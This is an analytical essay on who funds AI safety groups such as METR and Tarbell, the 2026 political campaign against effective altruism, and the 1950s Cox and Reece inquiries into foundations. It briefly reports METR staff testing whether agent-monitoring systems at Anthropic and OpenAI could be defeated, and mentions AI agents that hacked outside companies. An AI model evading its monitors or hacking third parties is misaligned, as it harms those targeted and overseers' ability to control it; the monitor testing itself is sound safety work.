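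METR has run roughly comparable tests at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported new weaknesses at both companies. If it were protecting Anthropic, one might expect it to report problems only at OpenAI, but one exercise at each company is too little evidence to rule out a milder bias.

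Anthropic's control over publication is a more serious limit on what the reviews can show. The company had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company. But outsiders might not learn of a review that a company vetoed, so the published reviews may not be all that were done.

METR had taken on that review under older terms. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced new terms that gave six METR staff near-employee access and dropped the veto, but kept a right to redact. METR published the first results under the new terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and included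 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their own AI development. The company would not give it to the committee either. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

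That may be a reasonable trade, since a report that helped every AI company move faster could do more harm than good. But it makes the friendships and the free access matter more, because readers cannot check the evidence behind METR's judgement. One remedy would be to have a second body, such as a government institute, read the unredacted report and state whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

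### The Tarbell Center

Bass's second target was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds individual stories on AI and places journalists in newsrooms for up to two years. Its fellows have worked at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times, according to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier. The title refers to the average payment per funded article, and single grants can reach $20,000.

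Tarbell's link to the donors is direct. Coefficient Giving's archive records two cash awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Wise reported that Tarbell acknowledges Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, so it is fair to describe Tarbell as largely dependent on donors who had invested in Anthropic, but the evidence does not support describing METR that way.

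Bass also wrote that Tarbell "publishes AI Doom articles" in well-known outlets. The outlets publish the articles, and their editors decide the content. Tarbell's rules are meant to keep its donors away from the journalism. Donors have no part in editorial decisions, a panel of judges scores grant applications, and Tarbell's staff do not see or shape stories before publication. Each funded story discloses the grant.

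The Dossier answers that choosing which stories to fund is already a form of editorial power. Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, and its guidance to applicants suggests subjects such as dangerous capabilities and companies' safety pledges. This objection is sound but limited. Even if reporters write freely, readers will see more stories on a subject if a funder pays for enough of them. An editor who doesn't have to pay for an AI reporter may also run stories that would otherwise have been passed over for others.

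The article also calls this an "influence operation" meant to frighten readers, but offers no comparison to support that stronger claim. A researcher could test it by comparing Tarbell fellows' stories with those by other AI reporters in the same newsrooms for tone, accuracy and subject. The applications that the judges rejected would also help, particularly any that proposed stories sceptical of AI risk.

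Tarbell's choice of subjects seems even less likely to protect Anthropic. A reporter funded to investigate safety pledges would find plenty of material at Anthropic. In 2026 the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists this among the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company. Coverage of such complaints might increase public fear of AI, as The Dossier says, but it might also damage the company whose shares helped pay for it. An unusual lack of Tarbell-funded stories critical of Anthropic would support Bass, but the post includes no check for one.

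The Dossier claims that readers have "no way of knowing" about the donor, although it opens by quoting the disclosure line at the end of the stories. That line names only Tarbell, so readers have to look up who funds it, just as someone dealing with a Horizon fellow in a Senate office has to look up who funds Horizon. Tarbell could add Coefficient Giving's name to the line in a few words. For a story about Anthropic, it could also disclose that the main donors had invested in the company.

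On 17 September the Washington Examiner published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). The title uses "allies" for several kinds of people, including an investor who no longer expects to profit, a relative by marriage and a friend at a neighbouring desk. The word also suggests that the donors want what the company wants, which is no longer obvious.

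### Moskovitz's reply and the complaint from safety advocates

Moskovitz has replied that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. If the transfer was irrevocable, as gifts to charities normally are, that is true of his personal finances. But the shares can still increase how much he and Tuna can give away, and so their influence over the field. His reply therefore does not address the part of the charge that concerns grantees.

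He has also tried to distance himself from the company, where he used to be a non-voting observer on the board. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times as the shares were about to start trading. He thought AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. An investor who cared only about the share price would not have said this just before trading began. His remarks are evidence against the idea that he wants his grantees to promote Anthropic, but they are little help in judging what the grantees think he wants.

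Some safety advocates have long worried about this. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, critics on the movement's forums complained that it would not fund people trying to stop the AI companies. They thought friendships between its leaders and Anthropic's might be a bigger problem than the shares. One guessed that grantees could criticise OpenAI freely, because the grantmaker had already fallen out with it, but that telling Anthropic to stop was slightly risky. These were impressions from people who had their own disputes with the funder. But they knew the field well and shared its concern about AI, so hostility towards AI safety does not explain their complaint.

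Bass thinks the money increases alarm about AI to help Anthropic, while the safety advocates think it reduces alarm where that might hurt Anthropic. They could both be partly right if the donors generously fund groups that test models and propose regulations but avoid groups that want to close the companies down. Holly Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving refused to fund PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake fits this pattern. The grantmaker could also have turned down such groups because it thought protests would not work, and the grants database doesn't show which reason applied.

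People in the movement still often criticise Anthropic openly. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes its dangers seriously, called the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. Amodei answered Calvin's list at length, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticised almost every day. Neither example shows how free a Coefficient Giving grantee would feel to criticise the company.

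To avoid conflicts of interest, METR mostly did not take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. Some people in the field say that METR instead took up a large part of what other donors had to give, which left other safety groups with fewer alternatives to Open Philanthropy. A rule that makes one evaluator more independent can therefore make the rest of the field less independent, unless the number of other donors grows.

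### Grants that rise and fall with AI shares

The stake could also make grantees' funding depend on Anthropic's share price, whatever anyone's motives. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If a private foundation holds the Anthropic shares and they are worth $7.7 billion, they alone would add about $385 million a year to what it must spend on grants and related costs. That is more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The foundation could spend the money on malaria instead. But if the shares halved in value, its required spending would fall by about $190 million a year, and a grantee that had expanded during the boom might have to lay off staff.

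New donors could strengthen the link. According to Stan, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding would depend on the success of the companies under scrutiny.

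One advantage of this arrangement is that if AI share prices rise because the technology is advancing quickly, money for safety work arrives when the field needs it most. But prices also fall for reasons unrelated to danger, such as higher interest rates or doubts about profits. If AI shares fall generally, a company short of money may be tempted to cut its safety testing, and its outside evaluators could lose funding at the same time.

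The donors could weaken the link by gradually selling Anthropic shares and putting the proceeds into ordinary investments. They could also set aside several years of funding for evaluators and journalists, which would protect those grantees if the market fell or a donor changed their mind. Anthropic's public listing makes selling much easier, once any restrictions on early shareholders have expired.

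## The campaign of September 2026

Government officials had attacked the donors before September 2026. Fortune reported in 2025 that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, blamed them for public distrust of AI. By May 2026 some of President Trump's allies also suspected that Humans First, a campaign group that recruits conservatives, was "astroturf" (a fake grassroots movement with rich backers), according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. In September these complaints spread much faster, and the Pentagon joined in within six days.

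### From a resignation to the Pentagon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The posts had 173 million views by 25 September.

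Critics soon looked into Coxon's past. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long tried to build human-level AI, argued on 15 September that Coxon had belonged to the EA movement before joining either company and had timed the resignation for maximum effect (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). Goertzel's evidence included a $20,159 scholarship that Good Ventures supposedly gave Coxon in 2022. The figure came from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, and Goertzel admitted that there no longer seemed to be a public record to check it against.

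If the scholarship was real, Coxon was probably worried about AI before joining an AI company, and the popular story of a programmer alarmed by his own work is misleading. But the scholarship is poor evidence that money explains the resignation. According to Goertzel, Coxon left two months before shares in Anthropic were due, and they would very likely have been worth far more than $20,159. Goertzel also thought the fear seemed "heartfelt", and a carefully planned resignation can still be sincere.

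Within days of the resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The response peaked on 14 September, when Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), an essay in The Free Press about EA's hold on the debate. He described "overlapping institutions and fortunes" that were paying for a struggle over who controls the future. Bass posted his claims about METR the same day.

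Also on 14 September, a Pentagon account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology was behind the calls for AI safety. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. Scribner (2026) collected these statements for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The administration's main reason for them, Scribner reported, was that caution would let China win the AI race. Three days later, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

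Commentators such as Bass and Sankar wrote about money, and readers can check at least some of their claims against grant records. When the complaint reached government, it shifted to loyalty and ideology, as in the Pentagon's slogan and Michael's remark, which tax returns cannot confirm or refute. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, kept attention on the donors by repeating his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

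A memo that reached the White House the following week covered both the ideology and the personal connections. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House staff. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the network's builders, although Amodei has denied being a member. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" described the family link to Open Philanthropy through Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Much of the rest of the memo was about abortion, veganism and shrimp welfare.

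This is the clearest case of an outsider taking the argument to the White House, though the report does not establish what anyone there did with it. Not all the critics were Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that EA's claims about AI safety were "bullshit". On the left, Futrelle argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation, 2026) that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of.

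Some accounts of the campaign also include Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his attack on EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" next to the Pentagon's September post. But Hegseth wrote those words on 27 February, according to a dated copy in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026). He was angry that Anthropic would not give the military unrestricted use of its models for every lawful purpose, and the post was not about who funds AI safety.

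Michael's hostility went back to the same dispute, during which he called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Both officials therefore disliked Anthropic months before Coxon resigned. The online reaction may have given the Pentagon an occasion to criticize the company and some material to use, but it probably didn't change many minds there.

### Who drove the reaction

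Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies, suspected that the industry was behind much of the backlash. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026), published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Johnston found that all nine had appeared before September and that each became much more common just after Coxon's resignation.

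Johnston attributed much of the posting to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House and the AI industry. The groups he named were:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which are political groups with industry ties
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes AI regulation and does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that pays for some of this advocacy
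- the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts
- the White House itself, which reposted the Pentagon's slogan

Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. He concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

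The data cannot fully support that conclusion. Johnston chose the accounts because they had taken part, so the analysis can show which of them posted most but not how much of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. Measuring that share would require a random sample of posts critical of AI safety. The search also finds only critics whose posts match the keywords, and AI tools can misread a sarcastic post or overlook a relevant one. Having a second person sort some of the posts without seeing the first labels would indicate how reliable the categories are.

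The sharp rise after 8 September is also weak evidence of a plan. Tens of millions of people had just read Coxon's posts, and critics of AI safety would have responded in large numbers whether or not anyone organised them. Johnston, like Weiss-Blatt and Sacks, infers coordination from shared backers, which do not prove it. Payments to the people posting, or a script that several of them received in advance, would be much stronger evidence.

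Johnston also has a stake in the answer, since he campaigns for the kind of oversight that many of these accounts oppose. By the standard he applies to the other side, readers would want to know who funds Model Republic, but that is unclear.

The analysis still helps rebut the claim that only the safety side has rich, organised supporters. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and funds political work on the laws that would govern them, so it has a more direct financial interest in those laws than most safety donors do. But this is not evidence for or against the criticism of METR.

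### The comparison with misinformation research

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as internet censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* on 21 September 2026. The article likened AI safety to the study of misinformation. It described both fields as made up of supposedly neutral experts who use fear, friends in industry and government ties to gain control over information.

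Misinformation researchers study how false claims spread, and during the 2020 election some of them also reported posts to social media companies. Republicans in Congress argued that these researchers had helped the government censor Americans, citing their federal grants and contacts with federal officials. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee demanded records from the Stanford Internet Observatory and other research groups, while conservative activists sued some of the researchers. Stanford cut the observatory back sharply in 2024. That June the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the government because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their posts to be removed. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled many of its grants for misinformation research. The field lost money and staff without any final court ruling that it had taken part in censorship.

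Aviv Ovadya is the foundation's main example of a person who moved between the fields. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to either banning Trump's account or restoring it, including delaying Trump's posts by seven days and making people answer comprehension questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. Two years later OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee that advised on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

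The example raises a reasonable concern, although one career cannot show that a whole field has moved. OpenAI used its programme to ask how AI assistants should handle public figures and disputed opinions, and whoever answers will affect what millions of people read. A conservative who thinks social media companies treated Trump unfairly has good reason to care who gives the advice.

The concern applies much less to METR, which the foundation also criticised, because METR doesn't decide what a chatbot should tell people about an election. The article treats "safety" as one activity, so its objection to policing speech extends to testing for dangerous abilities.

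The foundation also objected that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Bass had objected a week earlier to private donors who own shares in Anthropic, and METR already refuses payment from AI companies. An evaluator that tried to satisfy all these critics would have to rely on donations from people with no stake in AI, few of whom have shown much interest in funding this work.

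### Election money

In the 2026 midterm elections, people on the safety side also spent heavily on candidates, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Hashim and Irwin (2026) described the state of the contest on 16 October in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, published in Transformer, itself a Coefficient Giving grantee.

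| Group | Position | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most AI regulation | $28.4 million spent in total, over $20 million left |
| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety | $4 million in spending announced |
| Public First, backed by Anthropic | For AI safety | Another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety | $1.2 million spent against candidates whom Leading the Future supports |

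Hashim wrote that Leading the Future faced a safety coalition "willing to outspend it". The safety groups' spending in the table totals $8.2 million, which is less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent and equal to what it spent against one candidate, Alex Bores. The table omits some of the safety groups' earlier spending, so the real gap was smaller. Hashim's point is more convincing for the final weeks. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter and had spent about $4.65 million in the most recent month, some of it on Nate Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

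This money was an easier political target than research grants. Critics of a grant to METR or Epoch AI have to argue that research is a form of politics, but a super PAC is openly political. Public First is particularly open to attack because Anthropic would have to follow many of the laws that candidates backed by Public First might pass.

On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, added the new committees to the alleged network. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown and listed political action committees first among the organisations involved, ahead of the philanthropies.

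The committees and the charities mostly get their money from different sources. American law bars private foundations and charities from paying for election campaigns, so the Good Ventures Foundation could not legally fund a super PAC. Hashim named employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as one source of the safety side's money. A donor to the charities can still support campaigns by giving to candidates personally, as Moskovitz has done for Democrats. A critic who treats the whole group as one operation would need to show that the same people fund both the campaigns and the research.

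### What the campaign changed

The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Around 16 September, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had grown more in importance to voters in one week than in the previous year. A Politico poll cited by Fortune on 23 September found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini wrote that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks.

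Neither poll can show what effect the attacks had. The Blue Rose result came only two days after the Pentagon's post, so it mostly reflects the week of Coxon's resignation. It also measures how much people cared about AI, which can rise among both supporters and opponents. The Politico figure would need to be compared with an earlier answer to the same question. Even that comparison would not isolate the campaign's effect, because Americans had spent September reading about Coxon, AI agents that had hacked outside companies, and chief executives asking for a slowdown. Public concern might have risen further without the campaign, or the campaign might have worked on Republicans and failed with everyone else.

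To separate these effects, a pollster could show a message about EA donors to a random half of the respondents and an unrelated message to the rest, then ask everyone about AI risk and regulation. The difference between the two groups' answers would show whether the message persuades people, but not how many voters had seen it in September.

A month after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, his new AI task force held its first meeting and asked for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It also assigned Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. If the campaign was meant to stop the government from taking these risks seriously, it had not succeeded by mid-October.

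But the attacks may have affected who gets to advise the government. Officials can accept that AI is dangerous and still ignore organisations they associate with EA, and a task force that distrusts the existing experts might write weaker rules or choose different evaluators. Outsiders can't easily test this, because officials don't publish the names of people they decided not to consult.

Some opponents of the AI companies also wanted EA to have a smaller role, but for nearly the opposite reason to the White House's. On 19 November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. Safety advocates had complained about the ties to Anthropic for years, so the September campaign may not have prompted the article. But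 the campaign may have made its argument more attractive, because a group that wants Republican votes for AI regulation now has a practical reason to keep its distance from EA.

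## The Cox and Reece committees, 1952–1954

Kevin Bass wanted Congress to investigate the money behind METR. Congress has investigated large donors before. Between 1952 and 1954, two House committees asked whether tax-exempt foundations were using their money to help communism or undermine American institutions. The first, under Eugene Cox, largely cleared the foundations, but the second, under Carroll Reece, accused the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations of supporting subversion. The reports came less than two years apart, so changes at the foundations explain little of the difference. The committees disagreed mainly about what subversion meant and how much evidence it took to show a plan.

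### Why Congress took an interest

A few foundations were far larger than the rest. The *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) put the Ford Foundation's assets at $500 million and the Rockefeller Foundation's at $300 million. Slightly more than 1,000 foundations had endowments of at least $50,000, and together they held about $2.6 billion. Ford had about 19% of that total, and Ford and Rockefeller together had about 31%. The committee named the Carnegie foundations as similarly large but gave no figure.

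These are rough estimates, because the committee could not get the executive order it needed to read the foundations' tax returns. Foundations supplied only about 3 cents of every dollar Americans gave to philanthropy. They mattered more in research than that share suggests, because they paid for untried work that governments and smaller donors tended to avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation alone had made almost 30,000 grants.

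Suspicion of foundation wealth had begun on the left. *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road* (Byrnes, 2004) traces a series of hostile inquiries back to a 1916 report by the Commission on Industrial Relations. Critics then feared that foundations would serve the rich and block reform. By 1952 the most common fear was that foundations had turned against capitalism. The Cox committee called this reversal paradoxical and thought neither fear was justified.

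Two scandals had made the newer fear more believable. Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A jury convicted him of perjury in 1950 after he denied passing documents to a Soviet agent. The Senate had also just investigated possible communist influence at the Institute of Pacific Relations, a research body on Asia that got much of its money from foundations.

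Congress also had a reason unrelated to communism to be interested in foundations, since their tax exemption cost the government revenue. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals*, Reece argued on the House floor that Congress had "a right and a duty" to ask what taxpayers got in return. He put the probable cost to taxpayers in the billions. Foundation endowments totaled about $2.6 billion, so that figure could be right only as a total over many years, but his argument also applies to a much smaller sum.

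### The Cox committee's six months

Cox was a conservative Democrat from Georgia who had opposed President Roosevelt's New Deal, so the foundations had little reason to expect a friendly chairman. On 4 April 1952, the House adopted House Resolution 561, which directed the committee to find out which foundations were using their money for purposes other than those they were set up for, especially for "un-American and subversive activities" or purposes "not in the interest or tradition of the United States".

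The House provided $75,000 in July and wanted a report by 1 January 1953. The committee sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations. It asked the 60 to 100 foundations with at least $10 million about almost every part of their operations. Investigators interviewed more than 200 people, and the committee heard testimony from about 40 witnesses.

Those witnesses included the former communists Louis Budenz, Manning Johnson and Maurice Malkin, and Igor Bogolepov, a former Soviet official, according to *The U.S. House Investigates Tax-Exempt Foundations, pt. 1* (2022), a blog history of the inquiry. Former party members could describe what the party had tried to do, but the record of grants was better evidence of how far it had succeeded.

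Cox died on 24 December 1952. Two days earlier, the committee's counsel had read him the first half of the draft report, and he had approved that half. Brooks Hays of Arkansas (not Wayne Hays, who later fought Reece) took over as acting chairman. The report came out on 1 January 1953. It was fewer than 40 typed pages long and grouped the complaints against foundations into twelve questions.

| Question | The committee's answer |
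|---|---|
| 1. Had foundations diverted money from their founders' purposes? | Rarely, though some small family foundations might be paying relatives |
| 2–3. Had communists got into foundations or received grants? | Yes, but in few cases |
| 4. Had foundations favoured socialism over capitalism? | Not deliberately, except for a few small ones that communists controlled |
| 5–6. Did trustees leave the work to staff, and did a north-eastern elite hold the seats? | Trustees worked hard, but more should come from other regions |
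| 7. Had grants moved control of colleges to people outside them? | No view |
| 8–9. Did foundations favour internationalism and spend money abroad? | A few large ones did, and this was praiseworthy |
| 10. Did they accept that they were accountable to the public? | The large ones did, but many small ones resisted disclosure |
| 11–12. Did families use them to control companies or avoid tax? | Left to the House's tax committee |

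The committee concluded that Moscow had decided about twenty years earlier to infiltrate American cultural and educational bodies, and that the American Communist Party had set up a unit to work on foundations. It found that the party had captured a few small foundations and occasionally placed a supporter on a board or staff. Alger Hiss had headed a well-known foundation, but the committee found no official action he took there to help the communist cause.

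The clearest figures concern the John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation, which gives fellowships to individual scholars and artists. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of its fellows unfavourably, and another 41 had ten or more such citations. These 81 were at most 4% of its more than 2,000 fellows. The share who were communists may have been lower, because an agency could cite someone without proving anything. The committee said that unusual artists and writers were often nonconformists, and that a foundation could judge an institution more reliably than it could judge a person.

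The committee thought the total number of such grants across all foundations was alarming, but that they were a "surprisingly small" proportion of all grants. Foundations had made nearly all of them before a government agency exposed the recipient. The committee blamed the foundations for the same gullibility that had affected many loyal Americans, and judged their record good on balance.

To answer the question about socialism, the committee distinguished subversion from criticism. It used the word "subversive" only for communism and treated someone who wanted to change the economic system by constitutional means as a critic. It also distinguished studying a subject from teaching people to believe in it, so a university could take foundation money to study the Soviet Union without promoting Soviet ideas. It added that some Americans confused the "social" in social science with socialism.

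The committee did not answer the seventh question, whether the power to grant or withhold money had shifted control of colleges to people outside them, because it did not think it knew enough. It took the complaint seriously because it came from well-informed people who were well placed to see the problem. Donors could have this kind of power without any communist involvement.

The committee's main recommendation was public accounting by tax-exempt organisations. A draft law attached to its report would have required them to report their income, expenses, assets and every grant, including the recipient's name and the grant's purpose. An organisation that wilfully failed to report would have lost its exemption for that year. The government would have received donors' names but kept them private, because the committee feared that publishing them would discourage giving.

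### Reece's case for a second inquiry

Reece, a Tennessee Republican and former chairman of his party's national committee, had sat on the Cox committee but missed many of its hearings because of illness in his family. He signed the report but wrote in an added note that the committee had not had enough time, that foundations spent very large sums without public accountability, and that they had admittedly made questionable grants. He suggested that the next Congress continue the work.

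The complaint about time was fair, and the House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations made it too, noting that royal commissions in England had once spent eighteen years on 28,880 charitable trusts. But Reece promised the House much more than a longer version of the same study. He won money for a new committee in July 1953 by claiming that it could uncover the communist roots of a "diabolical conspiracy" to advance socialism, according to *Solid Foundations*, an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

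Republicans now controlled the House, and Reece's committee had three Republicans (Reece, Jesse Wolcott of Michigan and Angier Goodwin of Massachusetts) and two Democrats (Wayne Hays of Ohio and Gracie Pfost of Idaho). House Resolution 217, which set up the committee, widened the inquiry to include political purposes, propaganda and attempts to influence legislation. These were better subjects for a committee on tax exemption, because tax law already restricted political activity by charities.

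Reece also had more money than the Cox committee, which had spent about $50,000 in total. In February 1954 he asked for up to $120,000 more in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 433* (1954). René Wormser, a New York lawyer, became general counsel, and Norman Dodd, a former banker, became director of research.

*The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (Dodd, 1954) listed eight criticisms of the Cox committee's inquiry. Some were hard to dispute, such as that the inquiry was short and examined few foundations. Others assumed what the Reece committee was supposed to find out. For instance, Dodd complained that nobody had asked foundations why they did not support projects "of a pro-American type", which assumes that they did not. He also claimed that the Cox committee had not investigated the Ford Foundation. That is at least exaggerated, since the committee's report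 discusses Ford's foreign spending and gives the reasons Ford officials offered for it.

### How Dodd tried to prove a plan

Dodd's staff worked from November 1953 to April 1954. Dodd thought the foundations' own records could not show the effects of their grants, so the staff studied the recipients. They started with a large change in American life and worked backwards to its possible causes.

The change was the growth of the federal government. Dodd's assistant Thomas McNiece traced it across the years 1903 to 1953, and Dodd concluded that a "revolution" had taken place between 1933 and 1936, the early years of the New Deal, when responsibility for Americans' economic welfare passed largely to the executive branch. This had happened peacefully and with the consent of most voters. Dodd believed that voters would not have consented unless their education had prepared them to, and that foundations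 that funded education had therefore probably played a part. So the staff looked for a "purposeful relationship" between foundations, education and government.

Norman Dodd, the Reece committee's research director, described a group of national organisations that received foundation support as "tantamount to a national system of education", controlled by people the public had barely heard of. According to Dodd, the Social Science Research Council and the National Research Council produced the ideas for a new kind of education. The National Education Association, which had 520,000 members, and the American Council on Education supplied the demand for it. Bodies such as the Progressive Education Association and the John Dewey Society promoted it, and the American Council of Learned Societies seemed to oversee the system and choose its staff.

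Dodd's argument is weakest where he attributes the voters' consent to their schooling. By 1933 the Great Depression had given Americans a strong reason to want help from Washington, whatever they had learned at school. The dates in the report also fit his explanation badly. A voter aged 40 in 1933 had probably left school by 1911, before any of the three research councils existed, and the John Dewey Society began in February 1936, three years after the change had started. Dodd could reply that foundation grants had influenced education since 1903, but then the organisations in the supposed system would be much less important to his explanation.

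The organisations did have links, and Dodd reported that they described their own cooperation as an "interlock". But he added that a common interest held them together more than dependence on one source of money did. That makes the interlock weak evidence of donor control. Historians, economists and teachers had professional reasons to form national associations and work with one another.

The staff had also analysed survey responses from nearly 1,000 colleges, only a few of which had received the grants in question. Dodd gave an innocent explanation, that few scholars had at first been able to do the unusual work the foundations wanted, and that most of them taught at places such as Harvard, Columbia and Chicago. Grants had begun to spread more widely as other specialists trained. This plausibly explains why money clusters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a tightly controlled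 national system, since such a system would have missed most of the nation's colleges.

Two of Dodd's complaints are hard to reconcile. He claimed that foundations had steered American education for fifty years, but he also faulted them for paying too little attention to what their grants produced. One example was *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of race relations, which the Carnegie Corporation had funded with about $250,000. The book carries a notice that Carnegie did not necessarily approve of its views. Dodd saw the notice as a failure of responsibility, but it is also what one would expect from a donor that left the author alone. Dodd would have had much better evidence of steering if Carnegie had checked Myrdal's conclusions.

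Some of Dodd's examples do support a narrower complaint. The American Historical Association, which Dodd said foundations supported, had sponsored a 1934 report that concluded that the age of the individual was over and that some form of collectivism was coming. The League for Industrial Democracy began in 1905 as the Intercollegiate Socialist Society. Congress could reasonably ask whether such a group was educating people or campaigning, and whether tax-exempt money should pay for it. But Dodd chose these cases because they fitted his argument, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of other grants.

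Dodd was more careful than many people who later used the report. He wrote that the foundations' benefits to the public were beyond number, that they had all cooperated, and that his statements should "in no sense" be considered proved, because the studies were exploratory. He also noted that the government now spent far more on research than foundations did. The Ford Foundation still worried him because of its size, its income of about $30 million a year and its open ambition to solve problems on a world scale.

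### The hearings of 1954

The House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations held hearings on 19 days between 10 May and 9 July 1954. *House Committee Starts Hearing on Foundations*, a news report from the opening, predicted that the foundations would lose their tax exemption if the committee found that they had used money for political purposes. Senator Joseph McCarthy had recently threatened to seek the same penalty for institutions that protected suspected communists.

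Most of the early testimony came from staff and from critics of the foundations. One witness said that Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, which foundations had partly funded, weakened morals. Another objected that Myrdal's book found too much wrong with American society. Others criticised the educational ideas of the philosopher John Dewey and of Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago. These witnesses could show that foundations had paid for controversial work, but they mostly argued that the work was bad. Congress had no obvious way to decide whether it was, and their criticism was not evidence of why the foundations had paid for it.

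Aaron Sargent, a San Francisco lawyer who believed that the American income tax was part of a plot by socialists in England, testified for three days. Another witness read out a long list of eminent educators and called them communists or communist sympathisers. People on such a list could lose their jobs, and they were not there to answer the accusation.

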